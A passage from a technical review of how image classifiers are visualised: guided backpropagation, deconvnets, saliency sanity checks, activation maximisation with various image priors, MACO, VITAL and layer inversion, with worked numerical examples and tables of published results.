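*Striving for Simplicity* tested the rules on a network that shrinks its feature maps with strided convolutions instead of max-pooling. Without max-pooling switches, the deconvnet produced no recognisable structure for the higher layers, while guided backpropagation produced sharp pictures. Guided backpropagation can therefore be used on more networks, but the comparison was of sharpness and did not show that the sharper pictures were more accurate.

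### Why guided backpropagation redraws the image

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, showed that an untrained network can produce such pictures. They analysed a network with one convolutional layer followed by rectifiers, and a fully connected layer that outputs class scores. They drew every weight independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and assumed many filters. In their first theorem, they proved that guided backpropagation on this network approximately returns the input image, whichever class score it starts from.

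To see why, take one patch of the image, y, and write w for a filter and V for the weight that connects its response to the class score. The patch receives the sum, over all filters, of:

```
max(V, 0) · w    if w · y > 0,    otherwise 0
```

The forward rectifier keeps only filters that overlap positively with the patch. Because random filters point in all directions, the components of the remaining filters perpendicular to the patch cancel out, and their average has the same pattern as the patch. For example, if the patch has two pixels (1, 0) and the filters are (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), only the first two filters overlap positively with the patch. They add up to (2, 0), which is the patch at twice the brightness.

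The backward rectifier is just as necessary. It makes all the weights V non-negative, so the filters add up. In the true gradient, V is negative as often as positive, so the contributions cancel out on average and leave noise. The deconvnet's weights are non-negative, but it keeps filters pointing in every direction, and these average to zero. Nie and colleagues' second theorem therefore states that both the saliency map and the deconvnet give random noise in this network.

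The recovery is only approximate. With a finite number of filters, some noise remains. Nie and colleagues estimate that 3 × 3 filters on a colour image need at most on the order of a thousand filters for an error below 0.1. The average also has the same length for every patch, so faint patches come back about as strong as bright ones. The paper's acknowledgements mention that Leon Sixt pointed out an error in the proof of the first theorem. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) proves a similar result with weaker assumptions. The weights need not follow a bell curve, as long as they favour no direction.

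Max-pooling brings the deconvnet close to guided backpropagation. The largest value in a pooling window usually comes from an active rectifier, so the switches send the signal mostly to filters that overlap positively with the patch, much as the missing forward rule would. The match is imperfect because a window may contain only zeros, or several positive values of which only the largest is kept. Nie and colleagues suggest that this explains the texture-like artefacts in deconvnet pictures. Their account also fits the deconvnet's failure in *Striving for Simplicity*, where the network had no switches.

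Experiments with random weights agreed with the theory. In a network with 256 random filters of 7 × 7 pixels, only guided backpropagation produced a recognisable cat. With max-pooling added, the deconvnet did too. Small filters were essential. In a fully connected network, where every unit takes the whole image as input, even 70,000 random units gave a worse picture than 64 convolutional filters.

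### What training adds

The theorems apply only to random networks, so they don't establish what the pictures show in a trained one. Nie and colleagues give a looser argument for trained networks. Trained first-layer filters mostly detect edges, so patches without edges activate few of them and drop out of the picture. Higher convolutional layers filter out more. But the first fully connected layer, they argue, combines its inputs in much the same way for every unit, so the same filtered picture reaches the pixels whichever class is chosen. Their evidence that the units are alike in this way is that the weight histograms of two randomly picked units in VGG-16 look similar.

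Their direct tests are stronger. They used a trained VGG-16 to compute pictures from a photograph of a tabby cat, for the winning class and for several random classes. The saliency map changed greatly between classes, while the deconvnet and guided pictures stayed almost the same. They then took 10,000 ImageNet photographs, picked two random classes for each and measured the distance between the two resulting pictures. The average distance was much larger for saliency maps than for the other two methods, in both trained and random networks. In another test, they altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that VGG-16 classified it as a busby, a fur hat, and again only the saliency map changed much.

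To find out which layers matter, Nie and colleagues loaded trained weights into VGG-16 up to a certain layer and left the later layers random. As they extended the trained part up through the convolutional layers, guided backpropagation removed more of the background. Once the trained part reached the last group of convolutional layers, training the fully connected layers too made almost no difference. They also randomised single layers in an otherwise trained network. Randomising the first layer blurred the picture, randomising one in the middle left a clean picture with much of the background, and randomising one near the top of the convolutional layers left a clean picture without the background.

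Nie and colleagues conclude that guided backpropagation and the deconvnet are in principle unrelated to the network's decisions, but their results support only the narrower claim that the pictures hardly depend on the fully connected layers, which choose between classes. The pictures do depend on which patches the trained convolutional layers let through, and the network cannot use a patch that those layers block. So Yu and colleagues' comparison of how two networks treat the background may well reflect a real difference, but their explanation of the mousetrap has little support.

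### The chosen unit and the chosen photograph

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016), in *Salient deconvolutional networks*, had already asked how much these pictures reveal about a particular unit. They pointed out that the backward pass takes as input both the chosen unit and the information stored on the forward pass, namely the pooling switches and the record of which rectifiers were on.

Mahendran and Vedaldi kept the stored information from one photograph fixed and started AlexNet's backward pass from the most active unit, from a randomly chosen one and from a random mixture of all units in the layer. The pictures barely differed, especially for the final class scores. They concluded that the pictures depend mainly on the stored information and describe individual units poorly, particularly deep ones.

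Mahendran and Vedaldi measured how much information the switches and the rectifier record contain by training networks to reconstruct images from a layer's activations, with one or both as additional input. Networks given both had a 15% lower error than those given only the switches, and a 46% lower error than those given only the rectifier record. Neither contains the strength of any activation. Mahendran and Vedaldi compare them to the phase of an image's Fourier transform, which records the positions of the waves that make up the image. An image rebuilt with the correct phases and random wave strengths still has recognisable edges.

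Of the eight backward rules they compared, only those with a backward rectifier recovered the edges of objects. Yet the clearer edges did not help to locate objects. They used the pictures to separate objects from the background in 4,276 ImageNet photographs with known outlines. For AlexNet, the results were:

| Starting point for the segmentation | Pixels classified correctly | Overlap with the true outline |
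|---|---|---|
| True gradient | 82.8% | 57.1% |
| Same rectifier rule as guided backpropagation | 82.3% | 55.6% |
| Deconvnet | 75.9% | 48.3% |
| Fixed blob, the same for every photograph | 79.0% | 46.3% |

The speckled gradient map did slightly better than the sharp picture from guided backpropagation, and the deconvnet did no better overall than a blob that doesn't depend on the photograph. Mahendran and Vedaldi note, though, that the segmentation algorithm may favour diffuse maps.

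Mahendran and Vedaldi found that the true gradient also changes little when the unit changes, whereas Nie and colleagues found that it changes greatly. These findings can both be right if the saliency maps for different classes highlight the same object but differ in the speckle within it. The maps then look alike, although the pixel-by-pixel distance between them is large. The gradient is exact for each unit in either case, but a viewer who looks only at the highlighted region may not see any difference.

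Zeiler and Fergus's layer-by-layer conclusions rest partly on the photographs they chose for strongly activating a feature map. As Mahendran and Vedaldi observe, these photographs already characterise the unit before any deconvnet is applied. If all nine patches contain a dog's face, that is evidence about the unit whatever visualisation method is used. The grass example is weaker because it depends more on the backward pass picking out the right part of each patch.

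### Randomisation tests

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned this concern into a general test. If a picture explains what a network has learned, destroying what the network has learned should change the picture. They proposed two versions:

- **Random weights.** Replace the weights of a trained network with random ones, starting at the top layer and working down, and compare the picture after each step with the original. A variant randomises one layer at a time.
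- **Random labels.** Train a second network on the same images with shuffled labels. It can memorise the training images but does no better than chance on new ones. Compare its pictures with those from the properly trained network.

Adebayo and colleagues ran the weight test in 17 steps on Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet, and also ran it on smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They compared pictures by the rank order of their pixel values, with and without signs, and by two measures of visual structure. All of these measures were near zero for unrelated pictures.

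The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed, because their pictures changed substantially. Guided backpropagation failed, because its pictures stayed nearly the same whichever layer was random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided picture by the Grad-CAM map, also failed. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result, because the signs in its pictures became unrelated to the original almost as soon as the top layers were random, but a bird in the photograph remained visible after several steps. Integrated Gradients multiplies the gradient by the image, so the image shows through even when the gradient is random.

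In the label test, the guided pictures did change, but they still highlighted most of each digit, which would look plausible to a viewer. Adebayo and colleagues also showed that an edge detector, which uses no network, gives pictures very similar to those from some saliency methods. For an X-ray of a child's hand, a network trained to estimate age and one with random weights gave virtually indistinguishable guided pictures.

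The most extreme of these results is partly wrong. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, confirmed a bug in Adebayo and colleagues' code that kept the guided pictures identical when the early layers were randomized. In correct code, those layers affect the picture, as Nie and colleagues had found. If the same code produced the X-ray comparison, that example is unreliable too. The method still fails for later layers, since Sixt and colleagues found that the guided picture stays the same when the last layer of VGG-16 is randomized, although that layer determines the predicted class.

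The error still appears in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review that describes guided backpropagation as independent of the network's weights and training data.

### Other rules that lose the later layers

Sixt and colleagues extended the tests to a wider family of methods with changed backward rules. Some of these, such as one common form of layer-wise relevance propagation, pass only positive contributions down from layer to layer, so each layer multiplies the signal by a matrix of non-negative numbers. Sixt and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, a long chain of such multiplications gives the same pattern whatever signal enters at the top.

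As an illustration, suppose that each layer replaces two numbers (p, q) with ((2p + q)/3, (p + 2q)/3). Two opposite signals quickly become almost identical:

```
layers passed     starting from (1, 0)     starting from (0, 1)
1                 0.67   0.33              0.33   0.67
2                 0.56   0.44              0.44   0.56
4                 0.51   0.49              0.49   0.51
```

The changed rules produce nearly the same picture whichever of two classes the backward pass starts from. The true gradient keeps negative values, which can make the two pictures differ.

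The proof does not cover the deconvnet or guided backpropagation. Their rules change the signal depending on its sign, so the backward pass is not a fixed chain of multiplications, and Sixt and colleagues refer to Nie and colleagues' theory for these two methods. But Sixt and colleagues observed the same effect in experiments with 200 ImageNet photographs, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. They replaced the signal at a high layer with random numbers and measured how closely two such signals aligned as they passed down the network. Guided backpropagation and the deconvnet were among the methods whose signals ended up at least 99% aligned.

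Sixt and colleagues also compared each method's pictures for the correct class and a random one. Methods that lose information from the later layers scored very close to 1 on a structural similarity scale, where 1 means identical. The others, including gradient-based ones, scored between 0.4 and 0.8. This supports the interpretation given above of the disagreement about saliency maps, that they change with the class but keep much of their structure.

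They offer several reasons why so few people noticed. Nobody knows what the correct picture looks like, so it is easy to blame a strange result on the network. Standard test photographs usually contain one object, so a picture of that object looks right whichever class it is supposed to explain. And in some applications, simple local features are enough to make the prediction.

### Are the tests fair?

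The tests assume that a picture should change when the network does. With a single object on a plain background, a trained network and a random one may both respond mainly to the object, and an accurate picture would then look similar for both. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) therefore used images with several objects and trained networks to classify different ones. A network that classifies the digit in an image should give a different picture from one that classifies the shape beside it. Both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation passed these tests, highlighting the object that determined the label, so the paper finds no reason in the tests to prefer one method to the other.

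This criticism of the original test images is fair, but it doesn't establish that guided backpropagation shows what a chosen unit responds to. The networks in the new test had different tasks, so their convolutional layers could learn to filter out different objects, and guided backpropagation is sensitive to those layers. The failures that Nie and colleagues and Sixt and colleagues report occur within a single network, when only the class or the last layer changes.

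Another objection is that the test itself may produce some of the similarity between the pictures. Zheng and colleagues cite work by Binder and others showing that randomising a network from the top down tends to preserve the scale of activations, so units with large activations still contribute strongly. Binder and others also found that methods which do badly in these tests can do well when researchers cover the highlighted pixels and measure the effect on the network's output. Adebayo and colleagues presented the tests as a step towards stricter evaluation, not a verdict on existing methods.

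Even so, the tests have become routine. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) used the top-down version to check its own maps. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of methods that assign importance to inputs, says the typical fault of changed backward rules is that they fail such tests, and cites guided backpropagation as the example.

Zheng and colleagues interpret the same behaviour differently. They argue that guided backpropagation and its relatives show the input information a network uses, rather than scoring how much each pixel matters. On this view, a random network should produce a recognisable picture, because random filters also pass information about the image. The interpretation fits Nie and colleagues' experiments with partly trained networks, but accepting it means giving up the deconvnet's original purpose, which was to show what activates a particular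 feature map.

Some methods that use the gradient avoid being dominated by a single photograph. Mahendran and Vedaldi point out that a search for a unit's preferred image can start from random noise and update the switches and the rectifier record at every step, so no chosen photograph determines the result.

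## Searching for an image by gradient: preferred images and layer inversion

A gradient search starts from an arbitrary image, usually random noise, rather than from a photograph as saliency maps and deconvnet pictures do. It changes the image step by step along the gradient until a chosen unit has a high activation, or until a whole layer has the activations that some photograph gave it. We can run the resulting image through the network to measure whether it has the intended effect, which is not possible with a saliency map. But many different images usually have that effect, and the starting image and any added penalties determine which one the search returns.

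### Activation maximisation

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, proposed the basic method, activation maximisation. For a unit with activation a(x), they look for

```
x* = the image x with the highest a(x), among images with ‖x‖ = ρ
```

Here ‖x‖ is the norm of the image, meaning the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values, and ρ is a fixed number. Without the restriction there is often no answer. If a unit computes a weighted sum, doubling the contrast of the image doubles the activation, and this can go on forever. The steps are:

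1. Start with a random image, with every pixel drawn evenly from the range 0 to 1.
2. Compute the gradient of the activation with respect to the pixels.
3. Move the image a small step along the gradient: x ← x + η ∂a/∂x.
4. Rescale the image to norm ρ, which Erhan and colleagues set to the average norm of the images in their dataset.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the activation barely rises any more.

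For a unit in the first layer, the preferred image is the filter itself, up to a scaling factor. For the edge filter of the striped-image example, this image has a negative left column, a positive right column and a middle column of exactly zero. The unit ignores the middle column, so the zero comes from the norm restriction, because any nonzero value there would leave less of the norm for the two columns that affect the unit.

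In higher layers, the search finds only a local maximum, an image that no small change can improve. Suppose a unit takes one pixel x as input and computes ReLU(1 − |x − 1|) + ReLU(2 − |x − 5|). Its activation has a peak of height 1 at x = 1 and a peak of height 2 at x = 5, with a flat stretch between them.

| Starting value | Where the search ends | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 2.5 | 2.5 (the gradient is zero) | 0 |
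| 4 | 5 | 2 |

Only the third search finds the best value, and nothing in the first search reveals that a higher peak exists.

Erhan and colleagues therefore ran nine searches per unit, each from a different random image, and kept the result with the highest activation. To their surprise, most searches led to roughly the same image. They also fed the resulting images to the other units in the layer and found that each image mostly activated its own unit. However, they used two older kinds of network, deep belief networks and stacked denoising auto-encoders, and very small images (handwritten digits of 28 × 28 pixels and photograph patches of 12 × 12). With patches of 20 × 20 pixels, the searches no longer converged on a single image.

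In a convolutional network, the target can be a unit at one position, a whole feature map or a class score. In *Feature Visualization* (2017), Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert recommend maximising the class score before the softmax. The easiest way to raise a class's probability is often to lower the scores of the other classes, and an image that does this shows little about the class. Olah and colleagues are not certain that this is why maximising the probability gives worse-looking images, and suggest that the softmax may make the search harder.

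They also give a reason to search for an image even when photographs could supply strongly activating examples. If a unit's nine best photographs all show a bird on grass, the unit might respond to the bird, the grass or both. The gradient pushes the search towards adding grass only if grass raises the activation, so the search can separate causes from things that merely occur with them.

### How a penalty changes the picture

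Most later methods drop the fixed norm and maximise a(x) − λR(x), where R(x) is a penalty and λ is its weight. The penalty is a hand-written image prior. Simonyan and colleagues penalised the squared pixel values, as *Visual Language Modeling on CNN Image Representations* (2015) notes.

A two-pixel example shows how much the penalty matters. Let the unit compute 3x1 + 4x2, and penalise the squared pixel values:

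```
maximise   3·x1 + 4·x2 − 0.5·(x1² + x2²)
gradient   (3 − x1,  4 − x2)
```

The gradient is zero at (3, 4), where the picture matches the unit's weights. From (0, 0), each step with η = 0.5 halves the remaining distance, giving (1.5, 2), (2.25, 3), (2.63, 3.5) and so on. This objective has a single peak, so every start leads to the same picture.

Subtracting 0.5·(x1 − x2)² as well adds a smoothness penalty, which grows with the difference between neighbouring pixels. The gradient becomes (3 − 2x1 + x2, 4 − 2x2 + x1), which is zero at (10/3, 11/3). The second pixel is now only a tenth brighter than the first, down from a third. A viewer who reads the weights off the picture would conclude that the unit treats the two pixels almost equally, although the unit has not changed.

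| Prior | Picture | Activation 3x1 + 4x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared pixel values | (3, 4) | 25 |
| Squared pixel values and smoothness | (3.33, 3.67) | 24.67 |
| The same, with ten times the smoothness penalty | (3.48, 3.52) | 24.52 |
| No penalty, pixels limited to the range 0 to 1 | (1, 1) | 7 |

The activations in the first three rows differ by less than 2%, so running the pictures through the network would hardly distinguish them. The last prior removes the difference between the pixels, though it seems the most harmless of the four because real pixels have a limited range.

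### Why an unpenalised search produces noise

Penalties are hard to give up because, as Olah and colleagues describe, an unpenalised search on a deep network produces an image full of fine, meaningless patterns that activate the unit strongly. These patterns are "high-frequency", meaning that the brightness goes up and down over a few pixels. Traces of what the unit detects in photographs appear if the search runs long enough, but the noise dominates.

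Part of the cause lies in strides and pooling, which make the gradient itself uneven. Take a row of seven pixels and a filter of width 3 that moves in steps of two. It stops at three positions, covering pixels 1–3, 3–5 and 5–7:

```
pixel                           1  2  3  4  5  6  7
number of positions covering it 1  1  2  1  2  1  1
```

If all the filter's weights are 1 and each position contributes equally to the unit above, these counts are also the gradient. Pixels 3 and 5 rise twice as fast as their neighbours, so each step of the search adds stripes to the image. In two dimensions, the stripes become a checkerboard. Max-pooling also makes the gradient uneven, because it passes it back to only one position in each window.

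Olah and colleagues say that nobody fully understands the noise, and they link it to adversarial examples, which are images changed too faintly for people to see but enough to make a network misclassify them. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) makes the same link and adds that the noise appears less often in networks that resist such changes.

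This connection makes it hard to dismiss the noise as a failure of the search. The unit does respond strongly to these patterns, so a noisy image can correctly show what maximises its activation. Researchers usually want to know what activates the unit in photographs, so they use a prior to narrow the search to images that resemble them. But a prior that removes the noise also hides the network's real sensitivity to it.

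### Penalties, shifts and Fourier waves

Norm penalties keep pixel values from growing without limit, but they do little about noise, because a faint checkerboard has a small norm. Total variation penalises the noise directly by adding up the differences between neighbouring pixels. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, use this version:

```
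TV(x) = sum over all pixels of ((right neighbour − x)² + (lower neighbour − x)²)^(β/2)
```

With β = 2 this is the sum of squared differences, which is twice the smoothness penalty in the two-pixel example. With β = 1, the penalty for a sudden jump between two pixels is no larger than for a gradual change of the same size. In networks with pooling, searches then tend to concentrate the changes in isolated bright spikes. Setting β = 2 removes the spikes, but it penalizes sharp edges heavily and washes out the image. Blurring the image after every step has a similar effect. A bilateral filter, which smooths an image while preserving strong edges, does somewhat better.

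Another remedy is to shift, rotate or rescale the image at random before each step. Suppose the gradient adds a fine pattern, (1, −1, 1, −1), along a row of pixels. After a shift by one pixel, it adds the opposite pattern, (−1, 1, −1, 1), and over many steps the two cancel out. A patch of fur or a broad edge survives because most of its pixels still change in the same direction after a small shift. This prior favours patterns that still activate the unit when moved slightly, without penalising sharp edges as such.

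Olah and colleagues instead have the search adjust the strengths of the waves that add up to the image. These waves come from the Fourier transform and range from broad ones that span the whole image to fine ones that alternate between neighbouring pixels. They scale the strengths so that broad waves change faster than fine ones. This method leaves the peaks of the objective where they were, so it is not strictly a penalty, but it changes the path of the search, and therefore which peak it reaches and how far it gets before it stops.

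The two-pixel example has just two waves, the average m and the half-difference h, with x1 = m − h and x2 = m + h. The objective with the penalty on squared pixel values becomes

```
7·m + h − m² − h²
```

and has its peak at m = 3.5 and h = 0.5, which is (3, 4) again. Start at zero and use a step size of 0.25 for m but only 0.025 for h. After ten steps the picture is (3.30, 3.70), almost what the smoothness penalty gave. After a hundred steps it is (3.00, 4.00). A search that stops early therefore has a preference for smooth images even though its objective contains none, and the stopping rule becomes part of the prior.

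### Fixing the strength of every wave

The Fourier method works well on older networks such as VGG but poorly on newer ones. Fel and colleagues used it on the 1,000 class scores of a vision transformer, a type of network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. The resulting images had far more energy in the fine waves than photographs do.

Their alternative, MACO (magnitude constrained optimization), fixes the strength of every wave at its average over ImageNet photographs. The search can change only the phases, which set where each wave's crests lie. People recognise objects mainly by phase, so the search can still adjust what matters most for recognition. Fixing the strengths also halves the number of values to adjust and removes the need to tune a penalty weight. At each step, the method crops the image at random and adds noise.

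In a two-pixel image, a wave's phase is just its sign. If photographs had an average brightness of 3 and a half-difference of 0.2, MACO could choose only from (2.8, 3.2), (3.2, 2.8) and their negatives. The unit 3x1 + 4x2 has activation 21.2 on the first and 20.8 on the second, so MACO would return the first. The picture correctly makes the second pixel brighter, but the size of the difference comes entirely from the photographs.

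Fel and colleagues compared 500 MACO images with Fourier images for three networks. They ran the images made for one of these, ResNetV2, through six other classifiers. VGG16 assigned 90% of the MACO images to the intended class, compared with 20% of the Fourier ones, and the other five classifiers also did much better on the MACO images. Patterns that only one network responds to would not transfer like this, so MACO seems to suppress them.

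The cost appears in another test, on a vision transformer called FlexiViT, in which they removed parts of the method one after another:

| Version | Distance from real photographs of the class | Class score |
|---|---|---|
| MACO without its transparency mask | 617.9 | 5.05 |
| Also without random crops | 680.1 | 8.18 |
| Also without added noise | 707.3 | 11.7 |

The transparency mask hides the areas that the search hardly changed, and removing it barely affected the score. Without the crops and noise, the score more than doubled, but the images looked less like photographs. The most natural-looking image therefore scores well below the maximum that the method is named for finding.

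Fel and colleagues acknowledge that realistic images don't necessarily explain a network well. If a unit depends on something photographs rarely contain, an accurate picture might need an unnatural mix of waves, which MACO rules out. The restriction can also be too tight for other uses. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) starts the search from a photograph and, for MACO, keeps the photograph's wave strengths. On the InceptionV1 network, MACO gave slightly noisier images with less contrast than the Fourier method did.

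### Matching the activations of real photographs

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) searches for an image whose lower-layer activations resemble those of real photographs that the unit responds to, instead of maximising the unit's activation. The reasoning is that an artificial image that repeats one motif everywhere has too many high values in some feature maps, which comparison with photographs reveals.

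For a class, the method takes 50 random training photographs of that class as references. For an inner unit, it takes the 50 image patches that activate the unit most, each from a different photograph. It then compares each feature map's values in order of size. Suppose a feature map has four positions, with reference values of 0, 0, 1 and 5 in ascending order:

```
generated image's values             4  0  6  3
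reference values in the same order   1  0  5  0
difference                           3  0  1  3
```

The largest generated value, 6, is paired with the largest reference value, 5, the next largest with 1, and so on. The average squared difference between the pairs is 19/4 = 4.75. The search changes the image to reduce the sum of these averages over several layers. With many references, the method first averages their sorted lists.

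This comparison uses the sizes of the values within each feature map and ignores their positions. It can discourage an image with ten eyes, but it provides only indirect information about where the eyes belong. That fits the failures Görgün and colleagues report, including a Persian cat with an unrealistic structure and confusing pictures of ambulances and vacuum cleaners.

Photographs that activate an inner unit, such as a beak detector, often also contain unrelated things like grass, and matching all their activations would put grass into the picture. VITAL therefore uses layer-wise relevance propagation to estimate how much each activation contributes to the chosen unit, and multiplies the activation by that score. Sixt and colleagues showed that one common form of this method loses information from the later layers. If VITAL uses a form with this fault, the fault would also affect its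 pictures of inner units.

Görgün and colleagues generated three images for every ImageNet class with each method. DeepInversion, one of the methods they compared, raises the class score while also matching feature statistics. For the network ResNet50, the results were:

| Images | ResNet50 assigns the intended class | FID (lower is closer to photographs) | CLIP assigns the intended class |
|---|---|---|---|
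| Fourier | 21.3% | 422.4 | 6.7% |
| MACO | 29.4% | 360.7 | 12.9% |
| DeepInversion | 100.0% | 35.8 | 29.9% |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 58.8 | 66.6% |
| Real photographs | – | – | 69.1% |

FID (Fréchet inception distance) measures how far the features of a set of generated images lie from those of real photographs. Here the features come from ResNet50, whose activations VITAL is designed to match, so a good score partly reflects that design. CLIP, a separate network trained to match images with text, provides a more independent test. Its results for VITAL's images were close to those for real photographs, and 58 participants in a user study also rated VITAL's images higher.

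The low scores for the Fourier method and MACO are surprising, since both try to maximise the class score that decides the first column. In one example from Görgün and colleagues, ResNet50 classified a MACO image for "Maltese dog" as a silky terrier, with coral reef second. Their results for MACO are also much worse than Fel and colleagues' tests would suggest. The two papers used different networks and image sizes, and these settings matter. Enlarging the images from 224 to 1,024 pixels, for example, reduced MACO's score from 29.4% to 2.1%.

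Recognisable images are weak evidence about a unit, especially when the method starts from 50 reference photographs of the right class. In one test, Görgün and colleagues contaminated the reference set with 20 photographs from outside the class. The share of resulting images that CLIP assigned to the intended class fell from 66.6% to 47.3%, so the references had changed the pictures considerably, yet ResNet50 still assigned 99.9% of them to that class.

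A test on 90 inner units bears more directly on what the units respond to. Görgün and colleagues compared generated images with the 50 photographs that activated each unit most. Their score is the probability that a generated image activates the unit more strongly than one of those photographs does. It was 0.56 for VITAL, 0.31 for the Fourier method and 0.26 for MACO. VITAL's images activated the units about as strongly as the best photographs did, while images from the other two methods, which try to maximise the activation, usually activated them less.

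### Units that respond to several patterns

A single picture can mislead even when the search works perfectly, because some units respond to several very different patterns. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, 2016) gives the example of the "grocery store" class unit, which has to respond to rows of produce as well as to a storefront. Olah and colleagues found a unit in the middle of a network that responds to cats, foxes and the bodies of cars.

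The result of searching with such a unit depends on how the unit combines the patterns. If it takes the larger of two detectors' outputs, the search climbs the nearer peak, as with the one-pixel unit above, and does not reveal the other. If it adds the outputs, the search can raise both at once and create a blend of produce and storefront that no photograph would contain. Nguyen reports that generating each type separately gives more appropriate colours and a more coherent layout.

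One way to find the separate patterns is to start searches from different kinds of photographs that activate the unit. Olah and colleagues instead generate several images at once and add a term to the objective that rewards differences between them. For one unit, an ordinary search had produced an image resembling the top of a dog's head, with eyes. Some of the varied images had no eyes, which suggested that the unit responds mostly to the texture of fur. The photographs that activated it were consistent with this, including one of a spoon with a similar texture and colour.

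The reward for variety is also a prior. Olah and colleagues warn that it can introduce unrelated details, such as eyes, or make the images differ in unnatural ways. VITAL can separate patterns by sorting the unit's strongest patches into groups and generating one image per group. For one ResNet50 feature map, this produced a burrito and a dog's body, and for another, a submarine, a bottle of lotion and a bird. However, a person chooses the number of groups, and the method cannot show patterns missing from the photographs.

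### Inverting a whole layer

Layer inversion keeps the search but changes the objective. Instead of making one activation as large as possible, it tries to reproduce all of a layer's activations for a given photograph. In Mahendran and Vedaldi's version, Φ(x) stands for the layer's activations for the image x, and Φ0 for those of the photograph:

```
minimise   ‖Φ(x) − Φ0‖² / ‖Φ0‖²  +  λ1 · (sum of |pixel|^6)  +  λ2 · TV(x)
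```

The first term is the feature mismatch. The second keeps pixels within a normal range, since a sixth power is tiny for moderate values and grows quickly beyond them. The third is total variation with β = 2. The search starts from random noise and moves against the gradient for several hundred steps, then takes smaller steps until the result settles. It uses momentum, so each step includes part of the previous ones.

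The search uses only Φ0 as information about the photograph, whereas the deconvnet also needs the pooling switches from the layers in between. Dosovitskiy and Brox's up-convolutional network also works from the layer's activations alone, but it is trained to minimise the error in the image instead of the feature mismatch, and it learns the prior from data.

Mahendran and Vedaldi inverted every layer of a close copy of AlexNet for 100 photographs. The images from the first few layers were almost exact copies. Those from the later convolutional layers were still faithful but increasingly fuzzy. Those from the fully connected layers were arrangements of similar parts, such as several copies of a flamingo in different positions and sizes. Mahendran and Vedaldi concluded that the network gradually discards detail and position, and keeps a sketch sufficient for classification.

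The prior complicates this conclusion. The next table shows the average mismatch between the reconstructed image's activations and the photograph's, as a percentage of the average difference between two photographs. Layer fc8 gives the class scores.

| Layer | Weak smoothness penalty | 10 times stronger | 100 times stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 10.0% | 20.2% | 40.8% |
| conv3 | 14.5% | 14.4% | 25.6% |
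| conv5 | 12.6% | 15.4% | 25.7% |
| fc8 | 5.3% | 5.9% | 8.5% |

Mahendran and Vedaldi used the weakest smoothness penalty for the lowest layers, the middle one for the next group and the strongest from conv5 upwards, because the resulting images were easier to interpret. For conv5, this choice doubled the mismatch. The penalty blurs images, so some of the fuzziness in images from the higher layers may come from the penalty rather than the network.

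Weakening the penalty does not reveal the missing detail, though. With a much weaker penalty for the deepest layers, the activations still matched very well, but the images barely resembled anything natural. *Visual Language Modeling on CNN Image Representations* replaces the hand-written penalty with a model trained on natural images.

### Why many images fit

An image for this network contains 227 × 227 × 3 = 154,587 numbers, while fc8 outputs only 1,000 scores. Close to any image, the network behaves like a set of weighted sums, so there are more than 150,000 independent ways to change the pixels without affecting the scores. Rectifiers add to the ambiguity by discarding changes among negative values, and max-pooling adds to it by discarding changes among the smaller values in a pooling window.

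An image that gives the required activations is called a pre-image. The striped image from the start has many. Its layer outputs the four rectified numbers (3, 0, 2, 0), and so does this grey image:

```
original         also gives (3, 0, 2, 0)
0  1  1  0       0    0.5  1    0.5
0  1  1  0       0    0.5  1    0.5
0  1  1  0       0    0.5  1    0.5
0  0  0  0       0.5  0.5  0.5  0.5
```

The feature mismatch is zero for both images, so only the prior can distinguish them. The sum of squared differences between neighbouring pixels is 8 for the original and 2.75 for the grey image. A search with a smoothness penalty would therefore favour the grey image, and running it longer would not recover the original.

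Mahendran and Vedaldi show five reconstructions of the same photograph from the class scores of a real network. The five look different but are practically equivalent for the network. They treat this variety as useful information, because whatever differs between the reconstructions is something that the layer has discarded. But a handful of searches with the same penalty covers only a small part of the possible images.

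Shu (2026), in *From Preimage Search to Source-Grounded Feature Inversion*, ran a comparable test with three random starts. All three searches matched the target activations about equally well, but none produced an image that corresponded closely to the photograph those activations were computed from. Three starts are a small sample, and the paper is a preprint by one independent researcher, but the result agrees with Mahendran and Vedaldi's and with the prediction from the arithmetic.

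Shu's remedy, "source-grounded" inversion, replaces the search for pre-images with a single backward pass. It first runs the photograph through the network and keeps the resulting state, including which rectifiers were on. It then sends the selected activations backwards. An ordinary backward pass carries gradients rather than activations, so at each stage a linear map, fitted beforehand on other images, turns the signal into an estimate of the activations one stage below. A second map corrects part of the remaining error.

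This removes the dependence on a random start by supplying more information about the photograph. The deconvnet does the same with its switches, and Mahendran and Vedaldi found that such stored information can dominate the picture. When Shu tested for this, setting the selected activations to zero gave an empty image, and selecting different feature maps gave different structures, so the picture depends on the features. Swapping in the stored state from another photograph also changed the result, so the picture also depends on that state. Shu doesn't claim that the output would reproduce the activations, so the usual check doesn't apply.

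### What running the network can confirm

One forward pass through the network gives the exact activation of a preferred image or the exact feature mismatch of a pre-image, whatever prior the search used. This is a stronger guarantee than the gradient gives, because the gradient covers only small changes to one image. However, a high activation shows only that this is one image that activates the unit, and a small mismatch shows only that this is one image that the layer hardly distinguishes from the photograph. Neither proves that the image is typical of such images, and the search cannot rule out better ones elsewhere.

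The check is worth running even for methods that maximise the activation directly, since Görgün and colleagues found that ResNet50 misclassified most of the Fourier and MACO images. The activation also needs a reference value, such as the unit's activation on the photographs that excite it most.

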